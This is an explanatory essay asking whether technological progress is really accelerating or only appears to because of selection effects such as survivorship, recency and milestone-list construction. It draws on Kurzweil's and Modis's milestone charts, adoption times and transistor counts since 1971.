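# Is technological progress speeding up, or does selection make it look that way?

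## What acceleration means and how selection can imitate it

Technological acceleration is the idea that the rate of technological improvement itself rises, so that each decade brings proportionally more progress than the one before. Futurists, economists and AI researchers have all proposed versions of it, usually based on long records of invention dates, transistor counts, the cost of a calculation or test scores. People compile these records after the fact, from what they remember, what survived and what was the best of its day, and each kind of selection can make a curve steeper. To judge whether technology has really sped up, we therefore need to define acceleration and understand how selection can and cannot change a curve.

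The belief that one's own period is changing fastest predates the computer. The American historian Henry Adams often visited the Paris Exposition of 1900. In *The Dynamo and the Virgin (1900)*, a chapter of his autobiography, he described himself lying in the gallery of machines with his "historical neck broken by the sudden irruption of forces totally new". He wrote that in the seven years since 1893, humanity had moved into a universe that shared no scale of measurement with the old one. He listed Copernicus and Galileo around 1600 and Columbus around 1500 as precedents, but thought that only the year 310, when Constantine set up the Cross, came close to matching 1900.

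*Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, an essay from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, collects later claims of the same kind. In 1970 the futurist Alvin Toffler thought the change around him was probably bigger than the industrial revolution. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil wrote that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, which would pack about 20,000 years of progress (at the 2001 rate) into the twenty-first century. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT wrote in 2014 that doublings now come much faster than they did for earlier technologies. ITIF takes the repetition as a sign that people always feel this way and are always wrong. But the repetition fits real acceleration equally well, because if technology had accelerated all along, Adams, Toffler and Kurzweil would each have been right when they wrote.

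### Growth rate, doubling time and acceleration

The growth rate g of a quantity x is the yearly change in its logarithm, g = d(ln x)/dt. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, g is the slope of the line. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or roughly 0.69 divided by g. Growth is exponential when g is constant. Acceleration means that g rises, so the doubling time shrinks. A few indices, including some for AI systems, show steady progress as a straight line without a logarithm. For those, acceleration means a rise in the yearly gain in points.

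The table shows two invented series over fifty years. The first doubles every decade. The second starts at the same pace, but its doubling time falls from ten years to five.

| Year | Steady series | Gain over the decade | Growth rate per year | Accelerating series | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | | 1 | |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 6.9% | 2 | 6.9% |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 6.9% | 5 | 9.2% |
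| 30 | 8 | 4 | 6.9% | 15 | 11.0% |
| 40 | 16 | 8 | 6.9% | 52.5 | 12.5% |
| 50 | 32 | 16 | 6.9% | 210 | 13.9% |

Someone who lives through the steady series will feel it speed up. By year 50, the last decade has added 16 units, while the forty years before it added 15. An observer in year 50 can truthfully say that the past ten years brought more than all the earlier ones together, and an observer in year 20, 30 or 40 could say the same. The gains get bigger even though the growth rate is constant, because the same percentage applies to a bigger base.

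In *A Law of Acceleration (1904)*, in the Standard Ebooks edition, Adams estimated that the world's coal output had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and he called this a "rate of acceleration". But a constant doubling time means a constant growth rate, as in the steady column of the table. He checked his estimate against the power of ocean steamers. Halving the 30,000 horsepower of 1905 every ten years gave him 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough, but this is also a constant growth rate. His account includes real acceleration only because he assumed a doubling time of twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century. Moving from there to ten years would raise the growth rate substantially, from 2.8% or 1.4% a year to 6.9%. But Adams had no statistics before about 1820, and he remarked that the exact period mattered little until one admitted the acceleration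 itself. The acceleration therefore depends on the earlier growth rate he assumed, not on anything he could measure.

### Recency bias and survivorship bias

A selection effect is a pattern in data caused by how items got into the record rather than by what happened. Two matter most for the history of technology.

Recency bias is the tendency to give recent events more notice or weight than equally important older ones. The smartphone is the usual example. ITIF points out that commentators hold up their phones as proof of exponential change, even though the phone continues four or five decades of steady advance in computing platforms. It adds that most of daily life, such as cooking, driving and caring for elderly parents, changes slowly and attracts no comment.

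Some people, however, remember more progress in the past than in the present. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that he had seen less progress than his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent in those years. Readers objected that he had chosen his inventions selectively. One reader had started with the same impression as Nordmann, but changed his mind after writing a long list of changes since about 1957, including cash machines, satellite navigation and magnetic resonance imaging. People relying on informal recall can apparently reach either conclusion, depending on whether they think of a few large changes or many small ones.

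Survivorship bias means drawing conclusions only from the things that lasted or succeeded, because the failures have dropped out of the record. The consultancy Gartner publishes yearly "hype cycles" of promising technologies, and its list for 2000 included the 3D Web, micropayments and grid computing. A history written today will cover the smartphone at length but probably omit the 3D Web. ITIF's counter-evidence has the same flaw. To show that technology advanced just as fast in the early twentieth century, it cites US motor vehicle registrations, which rose from 8,000 in 1900 to 22 million in 1926, doubling every 2.3 years on average. That is close to the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. But the car was one of the most successful technologies of its time, and percentage growth from such a small base is usually fast.

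Survivorship alone can make a constant rate of invention look like acceleration. Suppose inventors produce 100 notable inventions every year, but inventions drop out of the record at a continuous rate of 5% a year as products become obsolete, papers go missing and people forget. After t years, the share that remains is e^(−0.05t), which is about 8% for inventions fifty years old. A historian who counts the surviving entries will find 8 from fifty years ago and 100 from this year, so the present will look twelve times as inventive. On a logarithmic scale, the yearly count will rise in a straight line, doubling about every 14 years. Since a count of inventions per year is already a measure of speed, a rise in that count looks like acceleration.

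Evolutionary biologists see the same effect in family trees reconstructed from living species. Sean Nee, Robert May and Paul Harvey worked out the mathematics in 1994, using a model in which every lineage has a fixed chance per year of splitting in two and a fixed chance of dying out. A tree of living species omits old lineages that have died out, but it includes young ones that will die out soon but haven't yet. Growth in the number of lineages therefore seems to speed up toward the present. Biologists call this the "pull of the present".

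Selection can make steady growth look like strong acceleration. *History is written by the victors* (Budd and Mann, 2018) gives an example with constant rates of 0.5107 splits and 0.5 extinctions per species per million years, which leaves 10,000 living species after 500 million years. In a tree reconstructed from those living species, the apparent growth rate at any date equals the splitting rate times the probability that a lineage alive then still has descendants today. That probability is about 2% deep in the past and 100% at the present, so the apparent growth rate rises from 0.0107 to 0.5107 per million years. Half of this almost fifty-fold rise happens in the last two million years.

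Survivorship can also make growth appear to slow down. Budd and Mann focus mainly on the "push of the past". Groups that lasted tend to be those that happened to split rapidly at the start, so survivors show fast early growth followed by a slowdown. A historian who studies only successful technologies should expect some of this too. Evolutionary trees of living species ought to show the pull of the present, but most show no change or a slowdown, for reasons that biologists still dispute. So even a well-understood bias is not enough to predict what a given data set will look like.

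No statistical method can recover the true history of an evolutionary tree from its surviving species alone. In *Extant timetrees are consistent with a myriad of diversification histories* (2020), Louca and Pennell proved that for any history of splitting and extinction rates, infinitely many others would produce the same tree of living species with the same probability. They fitted one history to a tree of 79,874 seed plants, then constructed another with the opposite trends over time that fits equally well. More data of the same kind does not help, but fossils do, because they are evidence of the lineages that died out. The closest equivalent for technology would be old catalogues, patent files and trade journals, which recorded products before anyone knew which would last.

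### Frontier series and growing fields

Many charts of technical progress are frontier series, which include only record-setting items, such as the best chip or AI model to date. A record depends on how good the typical entrant is and how many entrants there are.

If entrants' performance follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around a fixed average, the expected best of 10 is 1.54 standard deviations above that average and the expected best of 100 is 2.51 above, according to the exact values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives the expected distance from worst to best as 3.078 and 5.015 standard deviations, and halving these produces the same figures. Increasing the field from 10 to 100 therefore raises the expected record by almost one standard deviation, even though the underlying technology has not improved.

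The returns from more draws diminish quickly. The expected best of n draws stays below √(2 ln n) standard deviations, and even ten billion draws bring it only to about 6.45. If the field grows tenfold every decade, the first step from 10 to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, and the next, from 100 to 1,000, adds about 0.73. A field that multiplies at a steady pace therefore adds less to the frontier each decade, which is the reverse of acceleration. For growth in the field to imitate acceleration, entry has to surge at some point, for example when a technology becomes fashionable and the field grows from ten laboratories to a thousand within a few years.

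The mathematics of records gives a similar result for how often they fall. With one new entrant a year and no improvement, the chance that the nth entrant sets a record is 1/n, because each of the n is equally likely to be the best. The physicist Joachim Krug, in *Records in a changing world* (2007), reviews the effects of relaxing these assumptions. If the number of entrants grows by a factor a each round, the chance of a record settles at (a − 1)/a. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) traces this result to a 1975 model by Yang, who wanted to know why Olympic records fell so often. Yang estimated that the population of athletes grew by about 8% between one Games and the next, which gives a chance of about 7% per event, far too low to explain the records. Later researchers tried a model in which the athletes themselves improve by a fixed amount each round. That model also gives a constant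 rate of records in the long run, so a steady stream of records does not by itself show whether the entrants got better or just more numerous. Krug added a third case, in which the scatter between entrants widens as a power of time, and found that this only slows the decline in the record rate. The chance of a record does not rise in any of these models. For it to rise, the growth rate of the field would have to keep increasing.

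Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for the better one, provides an example of a best-of-many record. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best score. It identified 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. If all 27 had been equally good and differed only by noise in the voting, the best would still have scored about two standard deviations of that noise above the true level. The versions surely did differ, so this somewhat overstates the inflation. Several of the researchers also work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The paper found survivorship bias as well, since the organizers had retired 205 of 243 public models without announcing it. Private testing raises a company's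 score at the time, but it would steepen the leaderboard's trend only if companies tested more and more versions over time.

### When a filter can bend a line

The same condition holds for selection in general. The recorded logarithm of a technology's performance equals the true logarithm plus a bias b(t), the amount by which selection raises the record at date t. If the true growth rate is a constant g, the record grows at g + b′(t), where b′ is the yearly change in the bias. A constant bias raises the line without changing its slope. A bias that grows steadily makes the line steeper but keeps it straight. The recorded growth rate rises only if the bias grows faster at later dates or sets in partway through.

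Selection that treats all dates alike can exaggerate a technology's growth rate but cannot make that rate appear to rise. An author who charts the five steepest of fifty technologies will report inflated growth rates, but if all fifty grew exponentially, the five will still be straight lines on a logarithmic scale. To imitate acceleration, selection must treat some dates differently from others. Forgetting does this because older inventions have had more years in which to be forgotten. A surge of entrants does it too, as does searching many noisy series for one that has recently turned upward, because that search treats the late years differently from the early ones.

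The rule applies to one technology at a time. Suppose an old technology's performance doubles every ten years, and a new one starts at a hundredth of that performance but doubles every three. The old technology performs better for about 28 years, and the new one does after that. When the new one overtakes it, the growth rate of the best available performance jumps from 6.9% to 23% a year, although neither technology changed pace. This acceleration is real, since users get faster progress from then on, but it would be a mistake to conclude that either technology had sped up.

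## Lists of major inventions

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for acceleration over the very long run is his chart "Countdown to Singularity", published in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The singularity is a transformation of human life by machines far more intelligent than people, which he expects around 2045. The chart plots each major event as a dot, with the number of years since the event on the horizontal axis and the number of years until the next event on the vertical axis. Billions of years separate the earliest events, thousands of years separate agriculture from the wheel, and only decades separate the telephone from the computer. Both axes are logarithmic, and the dots fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

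In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev looked for the data behind the chart. He could not trace the sources of one version, but found that another uses 27 milestones from a list by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. The first milestone is the origin of the Milky Way ten billion years ago, and the last is the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, dated to 1995.

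In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) says he made the list by collecting 302 events from fifteen timelines, sorting them into time buckets that get longer with age, and taking the peak of each cluster as one "canonical" milestone. He acknowledges that only twelve of the timelines were independent, that he added the dates to one himself because it came without any, and that another consisted of his own guesses. He also notes that one source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class.

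Korotayev inverted each gap, so that a wait of 125 years becomes a rate of 1/125 of a milestone per year. He then fitted a curve to the rates:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

This curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation (R² = 0.999). In the formula, the rate of milestones rises tenfold whenever the time left until 2029 shrinks tenfold. The rate is about one milestone per thousand years in the year 29, 2,000 years before 2029, and about one per century in 1829, 200 years before.

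This curve is a hyperbola, which rises faster than an exponential. Its growth rate is 1/(2029 − year), or 0.05% a year in AD 29, 0.5% in 1829 and 3.4% in 2000. The curve reaches infinity in 2029, which an exponential never does, although Kurzweil called the pattern exponential. If the list is a fair record of history, progress has been accelerating since before the Earth existed.

A second list gives almost the same curve. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled 20 "biospheric revolutions" without knowing of Modis's work, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. The two men shared no sources, and 27 of Panov's 30 references were in Russian. Only the origin of life has the same name and date on both lists. Yet Korotayev's fit to Panov's dates reaches infinity in 2027, also with an R² of 0.999. Korotayev had strong doubts about how both men chose and dated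 their events, and he began to take the lists seriously only when he saw how closely the two curves matched.

### Even spacing on a logarithmic timeline

A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), gives a simpler explanation. Someone who wants to fit all of history on one page and still include recent events will probably use a logarithmic timeline, with marks at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ago and so on. Spreading events evenly along that line automatically makes progress appear to accelerate.

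To see why, let t be the age of one event and u the age of the next, both counted back from today. If events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, log t − log u is the same for every pair of neighbours, so the ratio u/t is a constant k below 1. The gap between the two events is then t − u = (1 − k)t, a fixed share of t. This proportionality is the straight line on Kurzweil's chart. The rate of events is the inverse of the gap, 1/((1 − k)t), a hyperbola that reaches infinity today.

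If 27 events are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from ten billion years ago to five years ago, each event is 2.28 times as old as the next, and the gap between them is 56% of the older event's age. The table shows how close Modis's dates come to this spacing.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap divided by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way, first stars | 10 billion | 6 billion | 0.60 |
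| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 0.57 |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 0.34 |
| First hominids | 28.5 million | 12 million | 0.42 |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 0.75 |
| Domestication of fire | 325,000 | 125,000 | 0.38 |
| Rock art | 35,800 | 16,600 | 0.46 |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 0.55 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 0.63 |
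| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 314 | 0.58 |
| Steam engine, political revolutions | 225 | 125 | 0.56 |
| Modern physics, radio, car, aeroplane | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

Over all 26 gaps, the ratio stays between 0.34 and 0.90 and averages 0.54, with no trend. The first thirteen gaps, from the first stars to early *Homo sapiens*, average 0.53, and the last thirteen, from fire to nuclear energy, average 0.54. A real law of acceleration would have to work the same way on galaxy formation, animal evolution and engineering to produce this pattern. The pattern would need no such common cause if it came from a habit of list makers.

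The dates are too regular for chance. If the same number of events had fallen at random along the logarithmic timeline, about a third of the ratios would be below 0.3, but none are. This is probably because Modis's method merges events that are close together on a logarithmic scale, which removes the short gaps. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), a later version with 128 events, again uses time bins that lengthen geometrically with age. Its milestone for the early twentieth century combines 19 events.

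### Forgetting as 1/age

Forgetting can produce the same curve even if nobody draws a timeline. Suppose that important inventions arrive at a constant rate r, and that a historian includes an invention of age t with probability c/t. The list then has rc/t entries per year at age t. The total between two ages is rc times the logarithm of their ratio, so the list has as many entries from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 10 to 100 years ago. The entries are again evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline, although the rate of invention never changed.

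Modis himself raised this possibility in an afterthought to his 2012 paper. He wrote that people remember fewer events the further back they look, and that this "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

But measured forgetting does not follow 1/age. Attention to scientific papers, patents, songs and films drops steeply at first and then more slowly, roughly like the sum of two exponentials. Over long periods, exponential forgetting is too severe to explain the lists. If the slow part halved every 25 years, only about a trillionth would remain after a thousand years, and no one would list the invention of zero. The measurements cover decades rather than millennia, so they cannot rule out a slower decline later. Still, the 1/age rule makes more sense as a standard for inclusion that rises with an event's age than as literal forgetting. In the 2006 post's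 example, someone in 1600 would have listed as many great events from the preceding century as we would from the twentieth, but a list maker today would probably reduce them all to "the Reformation".

Modis counted back from 2000, so if the curve came purely from even spacing, it should reach infinity in 2000 rather than 2029. The 29-year difference is weak evidence of a real trend because it depends on very few points. Moving the end date from 2000 to 2029 adds 58% to the distance from the 1950 milestone, but only 5% to the distance from the printing press and even less for anything older. If each gap is a fixed share of the distance to the end date, Modis's dates give an R² of 0.9989 for 2029, 0.9986 for 2000 and 0.998 for 2100. R² is this high because the gaps range from 45 years to six billion years, and any curve that roughly follows such a range will account for nearly all the variation.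 On ordinary scales, the blog post's straight line through the same kind of data had an R² of only 0.7.

The 29 years also follow from a small correction to the forgetting rule. The probability c/t cannot hold for very recent events, because it would exceed 1. If the chance of being on the list is instead 29/(29 + t), it starts at 100% and falls to half after 29 years. A constant rate of one milestone every 14 years then gives exactly Korotayev's formula.

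That constant rate makes it hard to explain the apparent acceleration by forgetting alone. One milestone every 14 years would mean about 38 since the printing press, of which Modis's list includes five. This is conceivable, depending on how high one sets the bar for a milestone. But it would also mean more than 150,000 since the first stone tools, even though the same types of stone tool lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. Technology certainly changed faster in the twentieth century than in the Stone Age, however much historians have forgotten. The lists cannot establish how much faster, or whether the speed was still rising in the past two or three centuries.

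### Why independent lists agree

Modis and Panov used different sources, but their lists share a bias. Both compiled their lists shortly after 2000, and both lists begin billions of years ago and end within fifteen years of when they were compiled. Dividing each of Panov's gaps by its age gives ratios between 0.38 and 0.82, much like Modis's.

Korotayev was impressed that three fitted numbers agreed between the two lists: the power to which the distance from the end date is raised, the end date itself and the constant in the numerator. Even spacing fixes the power at 1. The shared vantage date puts the end date near 2000. The constant depends mostly on the number of events. For events spread evenly over four billion years, the constant is about 1.1 with 10 events, 1.5 with 20 and 3.0 with 50. Lists with 20 and 27 events should therefore have fairly similar constants, and Korotayev's fits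 gave 1.9 and 2.1. The end date also depends on the method, since Panov's own calculation from the same list gave 2004 rather than 2027.

The better evidence for real acceleration comes from counts of people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that world population since the year 1 had followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity in November 2026. Early population figures are rough, but they do not depend on anyone's choice of memorable events. *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), from the same blog as the argument about even spacing, found that Modis's milestone rate had risen in step with population over the past two thousand years. More people means more potential inventors. On this account the total rate of invention really did rise, but the rate per person did not. (The ratio in the title may be too high. Modis's list has a gap of 45 years after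 1950, when about 2.5 billion people were alive, which implies a figure closer to one.)

So population growth and selection both predict a hyperbola that ends near the present, and Modis's list has only six dates from the past two thousand years to tell them apart. The blogger suspected that population was the main driver over that period and that selection added to the effect, but did not test this. If population is the driver, the acceleration should already be fading, since world population stopped growing hyperbolically in the early 1970s. This is one reason Korotayev interprets the 2029 date as a turn towards slower change rather than an explosion.

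### Extending the chart

Kevin Drum tested Kurzweil's chart in 2005, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*. Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before the present, so Drum extended it to the previous month. The extended line implied that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Even spacing leads to a similarly absurd result. If every gap is about half the age at which it starts, an invention from a month ago should have had a successor about two weeks later.

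Kurzweil replied by email that extending a line on a log-log plot is not valid, because a logarithmic time axis cannot go into the future. He said the plot was only meant to show that a phenomenon had accelerated in the past. To project a trend, he wrote, one should use an ordinary time axis, as he had done in a separate chart showing how long communication technologies took to reach mass use.

He is right about the axis, but Drum had filled in three decades that were already over rather than extending the line into the future, and the line did not fit those decades. The reply also means that the chart can be used only to show past acceleration, which evenly spaced events can appear to show too.

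Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium) that the same chart would have pointed to "now" at almost any date, including 1800. This does not hold for Modis's milestones. The gap between the printing press and the steam engine is 93% of the time from the printing press to 1800. The preceding gap is 73% of the time from its own start to 1800, so the dots on a chart drawn in 1800 would bend away from the line. Kelly's claim holds only if someone listing milestones in 1800 would have included events that Modis leaves out. That is plausible, but only lists made at earlier dates can confirm it.

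Two earlier cases give Kelly some support. Korotayev notes that Henry Adams calculated a singularity of his own in 1909, and put it at 1921 by one method and at 2025 by another. The first date was twelve years away but the second was more than a century away, so this case supports Kelly only partly at best. The other case comes from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose *Postscript Re* (2000) recalled the feeling of accelerating social change in the 1960s. He suggested that a graph running from 1776 through the Civil War and women's suffrage to the civil rights and anti-war movements would have pointed to a singularity around 1969. He also asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curve he wanted. He noted that a pessimist could start with Sputnik, continue with Apollo and the space shuttle, end with the failed Mars missions of the 1990s, and conclude that space exploration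 was winding down.

### Modis's later check

Modis rejects the conclusion that Kurzweil drew from Modis's data. He assumed that all his milestones were equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so the change is inversely proportional to that gap. He fitted two curves to the change per milestone, using the milestone's number in the list instead of the calendar year. In the exponential fit, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so the gaps shrink by the same factor. Such gaps add up to a finite total, which is why an exponential in milestone number becomes a hyperbola in calendar time. In the other fit, a bell-shaped curve that Modis derives from logistic growth, change per milestone peaks around the 1990s and then declines. The two curves fit the past milestones about equally well but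 give very different forecasts.

*Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* compares Modis's forecasts with events twenty years after his first article on the subject. The exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he had seen none. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) lists implied milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and again reports no matching events. The bell-shaped curve put the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078.

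This is the closest any of these lists has come to an out-of-sample test, and the exponential trend failed it. The failure is evidence against continued acceleration after 2000, but not against acceleration before then. Modis also decided what counted as a milestone, and his own forecast looked better if he counted none. In 2012, when someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list, he wondered whether anyone would know what it was in a thousand years. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) includes a milestone for 2023 that combines artificial intelligence, big data and social media.

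Modis added the new milestone in the 2025 version, judging AI to be comparable in importance to the Internet. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the events in that version's data. The milestone's date, 2023, is fourteen years later than the exponential fit implied and ten years earlier than the bell-shaped fit implied, so neither forecast was accurate. Modis refitted the bell-shaped curve, which now puts the next milestone around 2050.

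The newest milestone in the original list was five years old in 2000, and the newest in the updated list is three years old in 2026. With ages counted from 2026 instead of 2000, the ratio of gap to age runs from 0.37 to 0.90, almost the same range as before. A hyperbola fixed on 2029 would put milestones around 2012 and 2020, but Modis lists neither. One new entry is thin evidence, but it favors a pattern that moves with the date of the list over a trend with a fixed end date.

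### Adoption times

The chart that Kurzweil recommended to Drum shows how long communication technologies, from the telephone to the mobile phone, took to reach mass use. Later ones took less time. The chart has an ordinary time axis, so the argument about logarithmic spacing does not apply, but it has its own selection effects.

The most obvious selection effect is survivorship bias. Failures like the 3D Web have no adoption time, so they are missing from the data. This creates a trend only if failures were more common in some periods than in others.

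A more serious problem is that a recent technology can appear on the chart only if it spread quickly. Suppose adoption times were always spread evenly between 5 and 45 years. On a chart drawn in 2005, inventions from 1960 or earlier have all had time to reach mass use, and they average 25 years. Inventions from 1985 appear only if they took 20 years or less, so the ones that appear average 12.5 years. For inventions from 1995, the limit is 10 years and the average is 7.5. The chart then shows adoption becoming more than three times as fast even though nothing changed. This effect matters for the newest entries, which make the trend look so dramatic, but it cannot explain a difference between the telephone and television, since both had ample time to spread.

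The result also depends on the start date chosen for each technology. The Internet spread within a few years if it began with the World Wide Web in 1991, but counting from ARPANET, the research network that sent its first message in 1969, adds 22 years. The mobile phone's start date could be the first handheld call in 1973 or the first commercial network in the United States in 1983. With only a handful of technologies on the chart, these choices can change the slope considerably. A sounder comparison would define the start date the same way for every technology and follow all the products launched in a given period, including those that failed.

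### Huebner's declining rate

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, drew the opposite conclusion from a much longer list, as Bailey (2005) describes in *Creative Accounting*. Huebner took 7,200 significant innovations since the end of the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology. Yearly innovations per head of world population peaked in 1873 and have declined since. He also counted US patents per head, which peaked in 1915, fell by half by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. He projected that humanity would reach a technological dead end by the middle of this century.

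John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, objected that patents per head had climbed back to 95% of their 1915 peak in the most recent data. He also thought the list missed much of modern progress, because new technology often goes into existing products without anyone noticing. The car appears as a major innovation, for example, but the technology in a Toyota Prius is very different from that in a Model T.

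A related objection is that historians have not yet recognized the importance of recent work. This bias is the opposite of the one in Modis's list, because it leaves out recent entries instead of old ones. It could well explain a drop over the last few decades. But the peak came about 130 years before Huebner's paper, so recognition would have to take more than a century to explain the whole decline. Smart's objection is harder to dismiss, because a history that records the first car but not its later improvements will undercount progress in any period that mostly refines earlier inventions.

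Huebner also divided his count of innovations by world population, whereas Modis counted milestones per year. World population rose from roughly 1.4 billion in 1873 to 6 billion in 1999, so the yearly number of innovations could have quadrupled over that time while the number per person fell.

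## Transistor counts since 1971

Unlike lists of great inventions, transistor counts hardly depend on what people remember. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a modern processor has billions of them on a piece of silicon, or die. Anyone with a 1971 processor and a good microscope can still count its transistors. Most makers also published the number when the chip came out, so historians don't have to decide decades later whether it mattered. The record does have a few gaps. For example, Garrett AiResearch built a processor for the US Navy's F-14 fighter in 1970, and the Navy kept it secret until 1998. Selection can still affect the record through the choice of chips, the unit of measurement and the date assigned to each chip.

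### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor when he made his first forecast in 1965. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) recounts that it concerned the chips with the lowest cost per component rather than the largest chips. A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it had, so adding components lowered the cost of each one, until defects began to ruin too many chips. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965. From the few chips that existed, he estimated that this number was doubling every year and extrapolated to 65,000 in 1975. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) quotes his view that there was "no reason to believe" the rate would "not remain constant" for at least ten years.

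In 1975 Moore lowered the rate, expecting the number of components on a chip to double about every two years by the end of the decade. Tuomi points out that he also switched from counting components on the chip where they were cheapest to counting them on the most complex chip available. Moore attributed a 20-fold gain since 1959 to larger chips and a 32-fold gain to finer dimensions, which together gave 640 components. He credited the remaining factor of 100, needed to reach 64,000, to "circuit and device cleverness", which he thought was nearly exhausted. Even the 64,000 total was generous, since his example for 1975 was a memory chip with 16,384 bits, which Intel withdrew within months.

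Moore never gave the famous doubling time of 18 months. By his account, a colleague at Intel got it by combining the two-year rule with rising clock speeds, although Intel's website still attributed it to his 1965 paper in 2002. Over ten years, a transistor count grows 1,024-fold if it doubles every 12 months, 102-fold if it doubles every 18 months, and 32-fold if it doubles every two years.

Moore's revision therefore implied a large slowdown, and the data match it. *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) found that transistor counts doubled every 14 months in the early years after 1959 and every 25 months later on. The growth rate fell from 59% to 33% a year. A chart that starts in 1971 leaves out most of the faster phase. Our World in Data says that counts have doubled about every two years for more than half a century, as Moore predicted, but this matches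 only his second prediction.

### Growth by decade

The table starts with the Intel 4004, the first single-chip processor on the market, which had 2,250 transistors (often rounded to 2,300). Later rows show the largest single-die processor released by each date and the highest density any processor had reached, often on a different chip. The table leaves out separate graphics chips and products with several dies.

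| Year | Largest processor to date | Transistors | Doubling time since previous row | Highest density per mm² | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,250 | | 188 | |
| 1981 | Motorola 68000 | 68,000 | 2.0 years | 1,920 | 3.0 years |
| 1991 | MIPS R4000 | 1.35 million | 2.3 years | 7,900 | 4.9 years |
| 2001 | Fujitsu SPARC64 V | 191 million | 1.4 years | 659,000 | 1.6 years |
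| 2011 | Intel Xeon (Westmere-EX) | 2.6 billion | 2.7 years | 5.4 million | 3.3 years |
| 2021 | Apple M1 Max | 57 billion | 2.2 years | 139 million | 2.1 years |
| 2025 | Apple M3 Max | 92 billion | 5.8 years | 190 million | 8.9 years |

Over the whole period, the count doubled every 2.1 years on average. The 1990s stand out as the fastest decade by both measures, and the years since 2021 as the slowest period. (The latest density may be too low, because several makers have not published the area of their newest chips.)

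The short doubling time for the 1990s depends heavily on one processor, made by Fujitsu. Replacing it with Intel's largest processor of 2001, which had 45 million transistors, raises the doubling time for the 1990s to 2.0 years. The 2000s then become the fastest decade, with a doubling time of 1.7 years.

The apparent steady acceleration in a series of Intel processors alone depends on the starting year. From 1971 to 2011, the doubling times for the four decades are 2.2, 2.2, 1.9 and 1.7 years. From 1972 to 2012, they are 1.9, 3.2, 1.3 and 2.2 years. The acceleration disappears because a few very large chips, such as the first big Itanium 2 in 2002, fall in a different decade. With one point per decade, a change of this size in the doubling time means little.

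Some of the growth in the 1990s also came from moving cache, the fast memory that processors need, from separate chips onto the processor chip. In 1998 Intel sold a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, and a couple of months later a version with 19 million. Tuomi explains that the extra transistors were cache. Memory cells also fit more tightly than processing circuits, so this change raised both the count and the density. Computers gained something from having the memory closer, but the jump did not come from a sudden advance in making transistors smaller.

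### What counts as one chip

A chip's transistor count is its density times its area, so the growth rate of the count is the sum of the growth rates of density and area. In Burg and Ausubel's later phase, density doubled every 33 months, or 25% growth a year, and area doubled every 8.3 years, or 8% a year. The sum, 33%, matches the growth rate they found for the count. Larger chips therefore accounted for about a quarter of the growth known as Moore's law in this period.

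Dies cannot keep getting larger, because the machines that print them can expose only a little over 800 square millimetres at a time. Nvidia's largest graphics processors measured 815 square millimetres in 2017, 826 in 2020 and 814 in 2022. Manufacturers have therefore begun joining several dies and selling them as one product. Nvidia's Rubin processor of 2026 has 336 billion transistors on two full-size dies and two smaller ones. The largest comparable product of 2021, from AMD, had 58 billion, so the count per product has doubled every two years since then. But each of Rubin's main dies has at most 168 billion transistors, compared with 57 billion on Apple's largest die of 2021, so the count per die has taken at least 3.2 years to double.

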